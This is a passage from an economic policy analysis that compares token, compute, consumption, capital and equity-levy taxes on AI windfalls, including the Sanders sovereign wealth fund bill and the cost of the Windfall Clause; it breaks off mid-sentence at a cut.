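Some proposals would tax AI itself. A compute tax applies to computing hardware or its use. A token tax applies to AI output, measured in tokens, which are pieces of text usually a little shorter than a word. Both taxes raise money even when developers make losses.

Korinek and Lockwood think the effect of a token tax depends on who pays for the AI. If a family pays for an AI tutor, the tax works like a sales tax. If a business pays, the tax raises the cost of an input and can push the business into a less efficient way of working. Suppose an insurer can process a claim with $10 of AI or $11 of staff time. A 20% token tax raises the cost of AI to $12, so the insurer uses staff. The government collects nothing, and each claim costs the economy an extra dollar. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore exempt business use, as a value-added tax (VAT) does by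 refunding the tax businesses pay on their purchases.

Under slow takeoff, AI is often only slightly cheaper than the alternative, so a tax on business use would change many decisions about whether to use it. In Anthropic's modest scenario, AI adds about $500 billion to US GDP in 2030. If a token tax reduced AI use by a tenth, and the gain fell in proportion, the country would lose about $50 billion a year. If businesses spent $300 billion on AI, a 10% tax would raise less than $30 billion. The economy would lose more than the government collected, and firms that were slow to adopt AI would have another reason to wait.

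The harm shrinks as AI gets cheaper. If AI can process the claim for $1 instead of $10, the tax raises the cost to $1.20 and the insurer still uses AI. A token tax is least harmful when AI is far cheaper than human work, but it then raises only 20 cents a claim.

A fixed tax per token would be worse than a percentage of the price. If AI costs $10 per million tokens, a $1 tax is 10% of the price. If the price then fell 13-fold, which is about what Epoch AI estimates for a year, the same $1 would be 130% of the new price. Developers could also reduce the tax by redesigning their models to fit more text into each token.

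Taxing AI use to change the insurer's decision may be justified, because the claims staff keep their jobs. Korinek and Lockwood cite work in which Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz find that, when redistributing income afterwards is costly, a tax on technology that replaces workers can steer companies towards technology that helps workers. Such a tax stops working once human labour has lost most of its economic value, so it suits a gradual takeoff better than a fast one. A slow takeoff may not displace enough people to justify the cost.

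*Preparing for AI's economic impact* (Anthropic, 2025) lists compute and token taxes among ideas for moderate disruption. Anthropic supports studying them even though they would reduce its revenue. Korinek and Lockwood mostly reserve compute taxes for a much later stage, because a tax on owning chips discourages companies from building data centres. They make an exception for companies that sell chips at monopoly prices. By their reasoning, taxing NVIDIA's monopoly profits would do less damage than taxing the chips its customers own.

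### Consumption and a falling labour share

US taxes take about a quarter of GDP. If all of that came from taxes on wages, the average tax rate on wages would be about 42% when labour earns 60% of national income, and 55% at the labour share in Anthropic's extreme scenario. These estimates don't account for people working less because of the tax.

Korinek and Lockwood calculate the most that a tax on labour can raise, allowing for changes in working hours as take-home pay changes. As a share of output, it is (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)), where α is the capital share and ε measures how strongly working hours respond to take-home pay. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46% of output at a capital share of 40%, 37% at 55% and 10% at 90%. Once the capital share passes about 71%, the maximum is less than the United States now collects from all its taxes.

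None of Anthropic's scenarios for 2030 comes close to that point. *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (Long, 2026) considers the worry overstated and opposes changing the tax base on the assumption that labour income will decline. The 2030 figures support this view to the extent that taxes on wages could still fund the government. But at a capital share of 55%, raising the maximum revenue would require taxing wages at about 82%, so governments would want another source of revenue long before they reached the limit.

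Korinek and Lockwood recommend consumption taxes because they do not penalise saving. Suppose someone has $125 and the tax adds 25% to prices. They can buy $100 of goods today. If they instead save the money at 8%, they will have $135 next year and can buy $108 of goods, so saving still earns them 8%. A 25% tax on investment income would reduce that return to 6%.

The consumption tax in this example is equivalent to a 20% levy on wages and existing wealth. It cuts what an AI shareholder's existing fortune can buy by a fifth, whenever the shareholder spends it, without making new investment less attractive. Korinek and Lockwood would distribute the revenue equally to everyone. Someone who buys $20,000 of goods a year would pay $5,000 in tax, so a $10,000 payment would leave them $5,000 better off. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that replacing all current US taxes would require a consumption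 tax of about 37.5%.

If a consumption tax were high, people would evade it or do more for themselves at home. If that kept the rate too low to support everyone, Korinek and Lockwood would accept some tax on ordinary returns to capital as well. Their formal result against taxing those returns also assumes that people can borrow and save freely, which many poorer households can't.

Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, agrees that consumption taxes will probably grow, but does not expect this to be a drastic change, because most rich countries already have a VAT and the US income tax exempts many kinds of saving. He is more concerned about displaced workers, and would consider using the revenue to subsidise work instead of paying everyone the same amount. He also defends taxes on capital because he thinks they make the economic system more legitimate, a benefit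 that could far outweigh the lost investment.

He may underestimate the practical difficulty of introducing a VAT. The United States is home to most of the leading AI developers, but it is the only G7 country without one. Congress would have time to create a VAT under slow or gradual takeoff, but under fast takeoff it would be setting up a new tax on almost every business while many of them were laying off staff.

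A consumption tax would reach a shrinking share of the economy if AI companies keep reinvesting their earnings and people consume less and less of what the economy produces. Korinek and Lockwood consider an extreme case in which AI systems own all the capital and use much of the output for their own purposes. Because a tax on human consumption would miss most of this economy, Korinek and Lockwood would tax the capital directly, much as a forester decides how much to cut each year. In their simplest model, the best annual tax rate on capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%. With different assumptions, including capital that yields 20% a year, it is about 11%. Weinzierl doubts that taxation would mean much if humans were no longer in charge of such systems.

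### A global tax on capital

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel say they would tax capital even if people still owned all of it. They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past. As capital accumulated, each new machine was worth less without a worker to run it, so returns fell and wages rose. Once machines can do all the work, accumulating capital no longer has to lower returns or raise wages. Nearly all income then goes to whoever owned the most capital at the start and saved the most afterwards.

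Wealth is already much less equal than income. On the Gini index, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means one person has everything, the United States scores 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. Private companies, which most people cannot invest in, now hold 19% of US corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000. Trammell and Patel conclude that a highly progressive global tax on capital, or at least on capital income, is essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme.

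They responded to economists' objections by adding a note accepting that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid out equally, would be more efficient in a fully automated economy. But they want to spread power as well as income, and this tax would still let ownership become completely concentrated. A consumption tax with higher rates for big spenders would come closer to that goal, but the rich could postpone their spending until a friendlier government cut the rate. Taxing land and other natural resources would avoid most of these problems, but those earn only about 5% of global income.

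The economist Brian Albrecht replies in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) that the tax would hurt workers for as long as labour still matters. He argues, much as Larks did against the Windfall Clause, that savers insist on a certain return after tax, so the tax prevents some investment and lowers wages. The easier it is to replace workers with machines, the more the tax shrinks the capital stock. Owners can't escape a worldwide tax by moving their capital, but they can still save less.

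Albrecht also doubts that capital will ever receive all income. For capital to grow without limit, its return must always exceed what savers demand plus the rate at which equipment loses value. Rapid progress makes AI chips obsolete sooner, so he suggests the required return could be as high as 33% a year. Capital's share of income might then settle at 70% or 80%, and wages would still be worth protecting.

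His objection is persuasive for slow and gradual takeoff, when investors have years to adjust. It is weaker over two years, because the owner of a finished data centre can't unbuild it. An unexpected one-off levy on existing capital would fall mostly on the owners, if investors didn't expect another. His argument also concerns the ordinary return that savers require, so it isn't an objection to taxing monopoly profits. If the aim is only to give everyone an income, a consumption tax does less damage than a capital tax. Trammell and Patel's case depends on also wanting to limit how much power a few owners have.

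Capital flight is a bigger obstacle, and fast growth makes it worse. Trammell and Patel imagine two countries with equal capital. One raises its tax, so all new investment goes to the other. If capital earns 5% a year and investors reinvest all of it, the low-tax country has twice as much capital as the high-tax one after roughly a decade. At 15% a year this would take about three years, and at 100% only one. If just one country taxed AI capital, it could lose much of that capital during a fast takeoff.

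### What each tax reaches

| Tax | If developers earn little | If profits sit in another country | If growth is explosive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess-profits tax | Other companies' windfalls, if it covers every industry | Almost nothing, unless countries divide profits by sales | Large reported profits, but little if companies can deduct all their investment |
| Compute tax | The usual amount, since it ignores profit | Only hardware located in the taxing country | More as hardware multiplies, though companies may build elsewhere |
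| Token tax on households | A percentage of sales, which shrinks as prices fall | Sales to residents | Little, since most AI may work for companies |
| Consumption tax | Customers' savings from cheaper AI, once they spend them | Residents' spending | Little until owners spend their gains |
| Capital tax | Any company whose value has risen | Residents' foreign shares, if the tax authority can find them | Reinvested wealth, unless it moves abroad |

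A consumption tax works best when competition keeps developers' profits low. Once rivals have forced banks to pass their savings from AI on to customers, the government can no longer tax those savings as excess profits, but it still collects consumption tax when customers spend them.

Countries without large AI developers have a harder choice. Suppose a US company earns $200 billion of excess profit and makes 3% of its sales in Brazil. An ordinary excess-profits tax would apply only to the profit its Brazilian subsidiary reported, which might be close to zero. A VAT would raise money from AI sales, but Brazilians would bear most of it through higher prices, and the company's foreign shareholders would keep their profits.

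Hebous and colleagues propose dividing a multinational's worldwide excess profit among countries according to sales. Brazil could then tax $6 billion of the company's profit, and a 10% rate would raise $600 million. They estimate that adding a 10% tax of this kind to existing taxes on all multinationals would increase global corporate tax revenue by about 16%. A country could adopt the method alone, but doing so would probably break its tax treaties. Agreeing on new treaties could easily take longer than a fast takeoff, so it would be better to negotiate them while profits are still modest.

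Under explosive growth, the largest gains may never appear as profit or spending. A developer worth $10 trillion might reinvest everything it earns, while its owners buy $10 billion of goods a year. A cash-flow tax would then raise nothing, a 25% consumption tax would raise $2.5 billion, and a 2% annual tax on the company's value would raise $200 billion. The tax lawyer David Gamage has suggested combining income tax with a low-rate tax on business wealth. Companies can manipulate their reported income and governments struggle to value assets, so he argues that each tax would make the other harder to avoid. Anthropic lists his proposal among its ideas for the fastest scenarios. But the developer in this example has no spare cash, so it would have to borrow the $200 billion or sell new shares, unless the government accepted shares as payment.

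## Taking shares instead of cash

Under an equity levy, a developer with no spare cash can pay by issuing new shares to a public fund. To give the fund a fraction s of the company, a developer with N existing shares has to issue N × s / (1 − s) new ones. A company with 900 million shares would issue 100 million for a 10% levy and 900 million for a 50% levy. Nobody has to agree on what the company is worth, because the levy sets the fund's fraction of the shares, whatever their price.

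Shares also suit fast change because their price can rise years before profits do. A fund that received shares this year would own part of the company's future profits. If investors' forecasts then prove too low, the shares rise and the fund gains without a new law. A government that buys its shares on the market benefits less because the price already includes expected profits. It earns more than an ordinary return only if the company does better than investors expected.

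### A levy and a tax on the same company

Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion and earns $40 billion a year. A 10% equity levy would immediately give a public fund shares worth $100 billion, while a 20% windfall tax on annual profits above $40 billion would raise nothing until profits grew.

The table below compares the two for four paths of the company's value. It assumes that share prices run two years ahead of profits, with each year's profit equal to 4% of the company's value two years earlier. It also assumes that the company was worth $1 trillion for some years before the levy, that it pays no dividends, and that the fund sells no shares. For simplicity, neither the levy nor the tax affects the company's value.

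| Company's value | Fund's stake after 2 years | Tax collected in 2 years | Fund's stake after 10 years | Tax collected in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | $100 billion | Nothing | $100 billion | Nothing |
| Up fivefold in ten years | $138 billion | Nothing | $500 billion | $77 billion |
| Up fivefold in two years, then flat | $500 billion | Nothing | $500 billion | $234 billion |
| Down 80% in two years, then flat | $20 billion | Nothing | $20 billion | Nothing |

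The difference is largest when the value rises fivefold in two years. The fund then has $500 billion of shares, while the tax has raised nothing. Even if profits had risen in step with the share price, the tax would have raised only $42 billion by then. A government couldn't quickly sell the shares for $500 billion, because the sale would push the price down, but it could borrow against them.

The ten-year totals make the shares look better than they are, because a share price includes profits investors expect after year ten, while the tax column counts only money already collected. Once the company earns $200 billion a year, the tax brings in $32 billion a year and the fund's tenth of the profit is $20 billion. The tax takes more than the fund's share in any year when profit exceeds $80 billion. If the tax were permanent, it would eventually raise more than the levy in both growth cases.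 The argument for shares therefore depends on how soon the public gets its claim, and on doubts about whether a tax would last.

The levy also costs shareholders $100 billion when the company's value stays flat and there is no windfall, so it is poorly suited to a designer who wants to take only extreme profits.

### Why a stake might outlast a tax

Dynan and colleagues point out that any government that taxes profits already has an implicit stake in business, and that raising the tax enlarges the stake. One difference they see between taxing and owning is that a president and a narrow majority in Congress can cut a tax rate, but would face larger political and legal obstacles to giving up shares. This matters most if AI makes the owners of capital much richer, because they could then lobby harder for a tax cut. A later government could still sell the fund's shares and spend the money, but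 it would receive the market price for them, whereas a repealed tax brings in nothing.

Shares are also harder to avoid than taxes. Companies move patents and profits between countries to pay less tax and leave more for their shareholders. A public fund would be one of those shareholders, so it would gain too. The protection is weaker when a few people control the company, because they could, for example, develop the next model in a new company of their own in which the fund owned no shares.

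Dynan and colleagues add that people might regard income from shares as earned, while taxes look like redistribution. That seems plausible if the public bought the shares or a company gave them away, but less so if a government took them by law. Investors would be unlikely to regard income from those shares as earned.

Their list of difficulties is longer. A fund that borrows to buy shares makes a leveraged bet on business, as Japan's government has done for decades. Much of AI's value may arise before companies list their shares, so a fund would have to invest like a venture capitalist to capture part of it, and accept some prominent losses. (A levy avoids this problem, because a private company can issue shares as easily as a listed one.) Limiting the fund to large American companies would give up some diversification, but buying foreign shares as well would lose some of the feeling that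 the country is in this together. If budget forecasts counted the expected return on shares without allowing for risk, Congress might spend money that never arrived.

A government could instead put the shares into individual accounts. Dynan and colleagues describe a range of designs, from non-tradable claims on a public fund to index fund shares that people receive as adults and may sell at any time. The faster the takeoff, the riskier it is to let people sell freely. Someone who lost their job and sold in the first year of a fivefold rise would miss most of it, and the people most likely to sell early are those who most need the money.

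### The Sanders bill

The most ambitious equity levy so far is in a bill before the U.S. Senate, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Bernie Sanders introduced on June 18, 2026. Each company it covers would issue new shares until the Treasury held half of every class, including the shares with extra votes that some founders use to keep control. His office's announcement, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, bases the $7 trillion figure on current valuations, which implies that the companies are worth about $14 trillion.

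A company would owe the levy once its AI sales passed $200 million a year, even if it was losing money. The bill counts sales from data centres, the chips and other equipment inside them, models trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and robots that work partly on their own. The levy would therefore apply to chip makers and cloud firms as well as developers, but not to most banks and drug makers that profit from using AI, although much of the gain may go to such companies under slow takeoff.

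A start-up with AI sales of $199 million would owe nothing, but at $201 million it would owe half its shares, so it might well turn customers away to stay below the sales threshold. The bill adjusts the computing threshold every year as training methods improve, but it leaves the sales threshold fixed. Over a slow takeoff, inflation and ordinary growth would then bring in smaller and smaller companies. A levy that rose in steps, say from 5% of the shares at $1 billion of sales to its full rate at $50 billion, would largely avoid these problems.

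The bill would give AI companies with other businesses 90 days to separate the two. Afterwards, the AI company could not share directors or form a joint venture with a company outside AI, or be owned by one. Alphabet would have to split its AI work from the search advertising that helps pay for it. Read literally, the rule would also stop Microsoft from keeping its shares in OpenAI. Ninety days is very little time for a split as large as Alphabet's, since Delaware alone took more than a year to review OpenAI's restructuring. But if the government allowed three years, a fast takeoff could happen before the companies had separated. The bill also sets a deadline for the levy, so a company could not postpone payment by separating slowly.

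The levy is less of a one-time event than its supporters suggest. Companies that pass the sales threshold later would also owe it. Whenever a company issued more shares, to investors or to its own staff, it would have to give the fund an equal number free. This stops a company from shrinking the fund's stake by issuing cheap shares to insiders, but it also makes raising money much more expensive, as a later example shows.

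An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the shares. The president would appoint its seven members with the Senate's consent, choosing four from lists by the Senate majority leader and three from lists by the Speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to one party. But if one party controlled both chambers, its leaders would write every list. Members would serve five years, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct in office.

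With exactly half the votes, the Commission could block any decision that needed a shareholder majority, but it could not pass one if every other shareholder voted against it. Since some shareholders rarely vote, it would probably win most contested votes. It would also put as many representatives on each board as its shares allowed. These directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even when this reduced the company's profits, and other shareholders could not sue them for it.

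Those goals conflict with sharing a windfall. Sanders wants the public to have the power to slow AI down, but he also wants the fund to pay for a decent standard of living. If the Commission slowed development and AI shares fell by 30%, the $7 trillion fund would lose $2.1 trillion. The added safety may be worth that loss, but a legislature should not count on both the fund's full value and the power to slow the industry.

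The Commission could sell part of a fast-rising stake and buy something safer, because the bill doesn't ban it from selling shares. The bill provides for annual payouts of 5% of the fund's value and adds only that no payout may require a sale. However, the Commission's mandate doesn't include diversification.

The bill has made little progress. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) shows that the Senate referred the bill, S. 4825, to its Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it, with no further action by mid-August. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described it as unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. Unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

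### Narrower levies and voluntary gifts

The idea of taxing AI companies in shares is older than the bill. In *Sharing the Algorithm* (2025), Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz proposed that generative AI firms, which make systems that produce text, images and the like, should make one-time tax payments in their own shares. Dynan and colleagues warn that defining an AI firm, or working out how much of a firm's profit comes from AI, would be daunting. A levy on generative AI firms would also leave out a company like NVIDIA if the law covered only those who make the models. Mark Garman's proposal, which Dynan and colleagues also cite, would have all firms pay. This avoids having to define an AI firm and reaches the companies that use AI well, but the levy would also fall on bakeries and railways that may gain nothing from AI.

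In an April 2026 policy paper, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund without a levy (Sizov, 2026, *OpenAI запропонувала пожертвувати 5% своїх акцій суверенному фонду добробуту США*). The fund could invest directly in AI developers and in companies that adopt their technology, and distribute the returns to citizens. Including adopters is an advantage under slow and gradual takeoff, when much of the profit may go to them.

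By July OpenAI had offered the US government some of its own shares. The talks were at an early stage, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). Sizov, citing a Financial Times report, writes that other AI companies would give similar stakes. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* gives a range of 1–5% and reports that discussions with White House officials had gone on for more than a year.

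A 5% stake would be much smaller than the 50% Sanders levy. At the $850 billion valuation reported in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026), 5% of OpenAI is worth about $43 billion, or roughly $125 per American. If every company covered by the Sanders bill gave 5%, the fund would start with $700 billion. But a gift needs no court to uphold it and takes effect as soon as both sides sign, so it could be in place before a fast takeoff, when a 50% levy might still be in litigation.

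If the OpenAI Foundation still owned 26% of the company, a 50% levy would also cut its stake to 13%. About $110 billion of the public fund's gain would then come from a charity that already exists to benefit the public. A legislature could exempt such holdings if it trusted the charity to spend the money well.

The Trump administration has shown interest in public stakes but has not explained how they would work. In June 2026 Trump confirmed that he had discussed giving "pieces" of AI companies to the American public, who would in effect become partners in them. Stan reported that Trump planned to meet the companies and had already taken government stakes in Intel and IBM, but that no legal mechanism existed for sharing AI equity with citizens. The Financial Times report in July suggested that any formal step would probably need Congress's approval.

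Trump ordered work on a sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, without mentioning AI. In *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, Leddy quotes Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute as saying that no formal fund exists and that an executive order cannot create one. So until Congress acts, a donated stake would probably join the government's other shareholdings, with no guarantee that citizens would receive anything from it.

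A company that gives shares to the government that regulates it may expect something in return. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI's offer of shares was partly meant to secure good relations with the administration and limit political fallout. Congress could reduce this risk by setting the same percentage for every company and leaving officials no power to negotiate.

### Confiscation and lost investment

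Critics of a compulsory levy object that it takes property from people who paid for it. The Sanders bill defends the levy on the grounds that AI is a public resource, because its value comes from humanity's books, art, code and ideas. According to Leddy, DeHaven replies that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled.

The comparison with oil is the weakest part of the bill's argument. Writers and programmers have a good claim to some of AI's value, but so do the researchers and investors who turned their work into products, and the argument doesn't justify a figure of 50%. If AI draws on the work of all humanity, people in Kenya or Brazil also have as strong a claim as people in Ohio, but the American fund would pay them nothing. A better argument for a levy is that today's share prices partly reflect rents, which a government can take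 with limited harm.

Courts might not accept even that. The US constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, which would be unworkable for a levy on shares. The bill calls its levy an excise tax on AI activity, and excise taxes are exempt from this rule. But the amount depends on who owns the company, not on how much AI it sells, so opponents could argue that the levy is really a tax on property. Dynan and colleagues think it is unclear whether a federal wealth tax would be constitutional.

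Like any one-off levy on existing capital, a levy on existing shares does little harm to investment that companies have already made. But investors in a new start-up would know that the company would have to hand over half its shares once its sales passed $200 million. If they had needed its value to rise twentyfold to make up for other start-ups that fail, they would now need it to rise fortyfold, or about 22-fold under a 10% levy.

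The rule on later share issues could do more damage than the initial levy. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion after the levy and has 2 billion shares at $500 each, half of them in the public fund. It sells new shares to raise $10 billion for a data centre worth exactly what it cost. Because it must also give the fund the same number of shares free, the share price falls to $495, so existing private shareholders lose $5 billion and the fund gains $5 billion. Those shareholders would break even only if the data centre were worth $20 billion.

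Few projects would return enough to justify giving the fund matching shares whenever a company issues new ones. Companies would use loans or past profits instead, and a young developer with neither would fall behind an established rival. The faster the takeoff, the more outside capital developers are likely to need, so the rule would do the most harm when investment matters most. It would be better to let new shares dilute the fund's stake as they dilute other shareholders' stakes, and to require matching shares only when a company issues new shares below the market price.

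Some analysts quoted by The Center Square expect the Sanders bill to drive AI companies abroad and put American ones at a disadvantage. The incentive to leave is large, because the owners of a company worth $1 trillion would save $500 billion by escaping a 50% levy, or $100 billion by escaping a 10% levy. But the bill would still treat many companies that moved as American. Companies already operating in the United States are also slow to move because their data centres, power supplies and staff are there.

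The more serious threat is that founders would start their next companies somewhere else. This would matter little in a two-year takeoff, since the winners probably exist already, but over thirty years it could drive away most of the industry. A high one-time levy on existing shares therefore makes more sense for a designer who expects a fast takeoff, while one who expects a slow takeoff should prefer a low rate that founders could tolerate.

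### A regulator with shares to lose

A government that owns shares in AI companies gains when they do well, including when its own decisions help them. DeHaven argues that such a government can't stay neutral, because it also buys from these companies, taxes them, investigates them and may have to prosecute them. If a new safety rule cut the value of AI shares by 10%, the Sanders fund would lose $700 billion on paper, and a 5% annual payout would fall by about $100 per person. Voters might punish the politicians responsible.

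Taxes create a similar conflict, since the same rule would reduce corporate tax receipts. But those receipts would fall over several years and few people would notice why, while the fund's loss would appear on the day the rule was announced. Such an immediate, visible loss could make a government especially cautious about regulating during a fast takeoff, when the companies are worth most and a safety rule may be most urgent.

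In *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, Kimball (2026) worries that the state would have an incentive never to let the companies fail. The bill prohibits the fund from rescuing them, but Congress could still use other money, and would be strongly tempted to if millions of people relied on the payouts.

Competition could suffer as well. The bill forbids the Commission to coordinate the companies it part-owns, but American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* questions whether anyone could enforce this when the Commission's directors share the same goals on every company's board. US antitrust law already bars one person from sitting on the boards of two competing firms for much the same reason. The objection is strong, although Sanders partly wants the companies to coordinate on safety. An agreement between rivals to test a dangerous model for longer is a form of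 coordination, just like an agreement to keep prices high.

Non-voting shares would remove the Commission's control over the companies but not its financial interest in them. A broader portfolio would help more. If the fund held shares across the whole economy, a rule that moved $50 billion of profit from AI developers to their customers would barely change the fund's value. The fund would also share in AI's gains when they went to banks or drug makers. But if one developer earned most of the windfall, the fund would own only a small part of that company.

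Sanders would lose his say over safety under either change. Safety rules that apply to all developers, whoever owns them, seem better for that purpose than shareholder votes. Dynan and colleagues note the opposite risk, that a government might start with a passive fund and then weaken the rules that kept it passive.

### If AI shares fall

Investors may have priced AI companies for a fast takeoff. If takeoff is slow instead, companies priced for enormous profits by 2030 would lose much of their value. If the government's shares fell by 80%, the fund would shrink from $7 trillion to $1.4 trillion and the payout would fall from about $1,000 per person to about $200, hurting anyone who had come to depend on it. Sanders' office claims that the companies would bear the losses and the federal government would not, but this is true only in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for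 its shares.

A government that bought its shares with borrowed money would be in a worse position. If it borrowed $100 billion at 4% and the shares fell by 80%, it would owe $100 billion, hold shares worth $20 billion, and pay $4 billion a year in interest. If the shares stayed flat for ten years and paid no dividends, it would spend $40 billion on interest and gain nothing. A levy moves most of this risk to existing shareholders, who give up the shares whether or not the windfall comes.

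Dynan and colleagues would consider having the government start with modest purchases, which would limit its losses if AI disappoints, and expand them if capital began to take a much larger share of income. This is sensible preparation for slow or gradual takeoff. It works less well for a fast one, because the government would expand its purchases after the price had risen. If it bought $10 billion of shares early and they rose fivefold, it would gain $40 billion. But the next $100 billion would buy only a fifth as many shares as it would have at the start, and the earlier owners of those shares would already have received the gain. A government that fears a fast takeoff therefore needs most of its stake in advance, or at least a binding right to receive shares later without paying the new price.

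## Binding companies before the profits arrive

A company can also commit itself in advance by signing a Windfall Clause. The expected cost of signing is lowest while a windfall looks remote. O'Keefe and colleagues expect immediate benefits: easier hiring, goodwill from customers and a lower risk of punitive taxes or expropriation. They warned in 2020 that time was running out to get companies to sign.

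### What signing costs

O'Keefe and colleagues used an example to show how little an early commitment could cost a company. In the example, a company in 2019 has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. If it does, it would owe $488 billion a year forever under their brackets. Otherwise, it would owe nothing. The example reduces the value of each payment by a tenth for every year of waiting, because shareholders care less about a distant payment than an immediate one.

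The first payment is 41 years away, so it is worth $488 billion × 0.9⁴¹, or $6.5 billion. Each later payment is worth nine-tenths of the one before, which makes the whole series worth ten times the first payment, or $64.9 billion. Multiplying by the 1% chance gives an expected cost of $649 million. That is about 60% more than Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave away in that one year. (Strictly, discounting at 10% means dividing by 1.1 each year instead of multiplying by 0.9, which would raise the answer to $1.08 billion.)

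Neither the date nor the probability suits a leading AI company in 2026. The table below changes both and keeps everything else the same.

| Payments start in | Cost today at a 1% chance | Cost today at a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 41 years | $0.65 billion | $6.5 billion |
| 10 years | $17 billion | $170 billion |
| 4 years | $32 billion | $320 billion |

Bringing the payments forward from 41 years to four multiplies the cost by 49, and raising the chance to 10% multiplies it by another ten. If the chance stays the same, each year of waiting adds only 11% to the cost, so under slow takeoff a company can delay signing with little change in the price. Under fast takeoff, a single research result could bring the date forward and raise the chance within weeks. The four-year figures are probably too low, because $5 trillion would be a larger share of a smaller world economy. If gross world product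 (GWP) were $150 trillion, the company would owe about $714 billion a year instead of $488 billion.

Investors valued Anthropic at close to $1 trillion earlier in 2026, according to Pollard and Grantham-Philips in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (2026). By the same method, a 10% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2030 would be worth about $3.3 trillion before tax, so those investors evidently thought such profits less likely than that. Their valuation implies an upper limit of about 3%, which assumes the company had no other source of value. At that probability, the Clause would cost $96 billion, nearly a tenth of the company's value. Founders may well be more optimistic than their investors, however, and have more say over whether to sign.

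### What directors may sign

Directors must act in the company's interest, so the legal argument that they may sign relies heavily on the low expected cost. O'Keefe and colleagues concentrate on Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Its courts apply the business judgment rule, deferring to directors who acted in good faith, with reasonable care and without a personal stake in the decision. If courts punished every decision that turned out badly, directors would avoid worthwhile risks.

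Donations must also be reasonable in size. Delaware courts use the 10% limit on tax-deductible donations as a guide. In one case, the court approved a settlement that included a gift to a museum worth between 7% and 17% of the company's net income, depending on who valued it. The $488 billion payment would fall just within the 10% guide, but payments from larger windfalls would be well above it. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing, not by the eventual payment.

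"The Windfall Clause" compares its proposed clause to stock options, which give someone the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg a large block of options in 2005, when investors valued the company at only $100 million. When he used them in 2012 and 2013, they were worth more than $5.3 billion. That sum would have been absurd pay for running a $100 million company, but the options were probably a reasonable reward when Facebook granted them.

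The analogy supports signing early much better than signing late. If Facebook had granted the same options in 2012, they would have cost its shareholders billions of dollars that day, and the directors would have needed a much better reason to grant them. A leading AI company in 2026 is in a position somewhere between Facebook's on those two dates.

We can test whether signing is still reasonable by calculating the yearly benefit that would cover its cost. With the same discounting, a benefit that starts now and lasts forever is worth ten times its yearly amount. The company in the 2019 example would need about $65 million a year from better hiring and goodwill, which is easy to believe for a large technology company. At a 1% chance and a four-year wait, it would need $3.2 billion a year, and at a 10% chance, $32 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's cash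 flow for the first half of 2026 at $3.9 billion. Goodwill alone is unlikely to be worth $32 billion a year to a company of that size.

Political risk gives directors a better reason to sign. A 50% equity levy like the one in the Sanders bill would take $500 billion from the owners of a $1 trillion company. If signing reduced the chance of such a levy by 6.4 percentage points, it would save them an expected $32 billion. But if the bill has less than a 6% chance of passing, signing can't reduce the risk enough to justify a $32 billion cost, and a legislature might impose the levy even on a company that had signed.

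The legal position of the leading developers has also changed since 2020. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, so their directors have more freedom to give money away than directors of ordinary corporations such as NVIDIA. O'Keefe and colleagues wrote about ordinary corporations. A company can also ask its shareholders to approve the promise, as Anthropic has done for a fund holding 5% of its shares. At a valuation of $1 trillion, those shares are worth $50 billion, which is more than the expected cost of the Clause if the chance of a windfall is 1%.

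The original argument, that signing is nearly free, therefore no longer works for a leading developer. Its directors could probably still sign lawfully, especially at a public benefit corporation with shareholders' consent, but they would have to defend a substantial cost. O'Keefe and colleagues say that signing would not by itself breach directors' duties unless windfall profits were imminent, at which point the legal argument fails. Under fast takeoff, an ordinary corporation could go within a year or two from finding the Clause irrelevant to being unable to sign it.

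Shareholders might also wait until the windfall arrives and then ask a court to stop the payments. O'Keefe and colleagues think this would probably fail in Delaware, because courts there are very reluctant to cancel an innocent third party's contract rights. In a 2012 dispute over the sale of the energy company El Paso, the court thought the shareholders would probably prove misconduct, but it still refused to rewrite the deal at the buyer's expense. A distributor that had signed in good faith would be in a similar position.

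The answer is less certain elsewhere. *England & Wales & Windfalls* concludes that signing would not breach directors' duties under English law, but that several differences from Delaware law could make the Clause harder to enforce. Chinese company law requires companies to "bear social responsibilities", which is promising, although O'Keefe and colleagues stress that they are not experts on it.

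### When rivals sign together

So far, the donation has been a cost that other benefits must cover. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) identify a benefit that grows along with the windfall. Companies that expect to share the prize have less reason to neglect safety in order to win it. Their model extends an earlier one by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman and works as follows:

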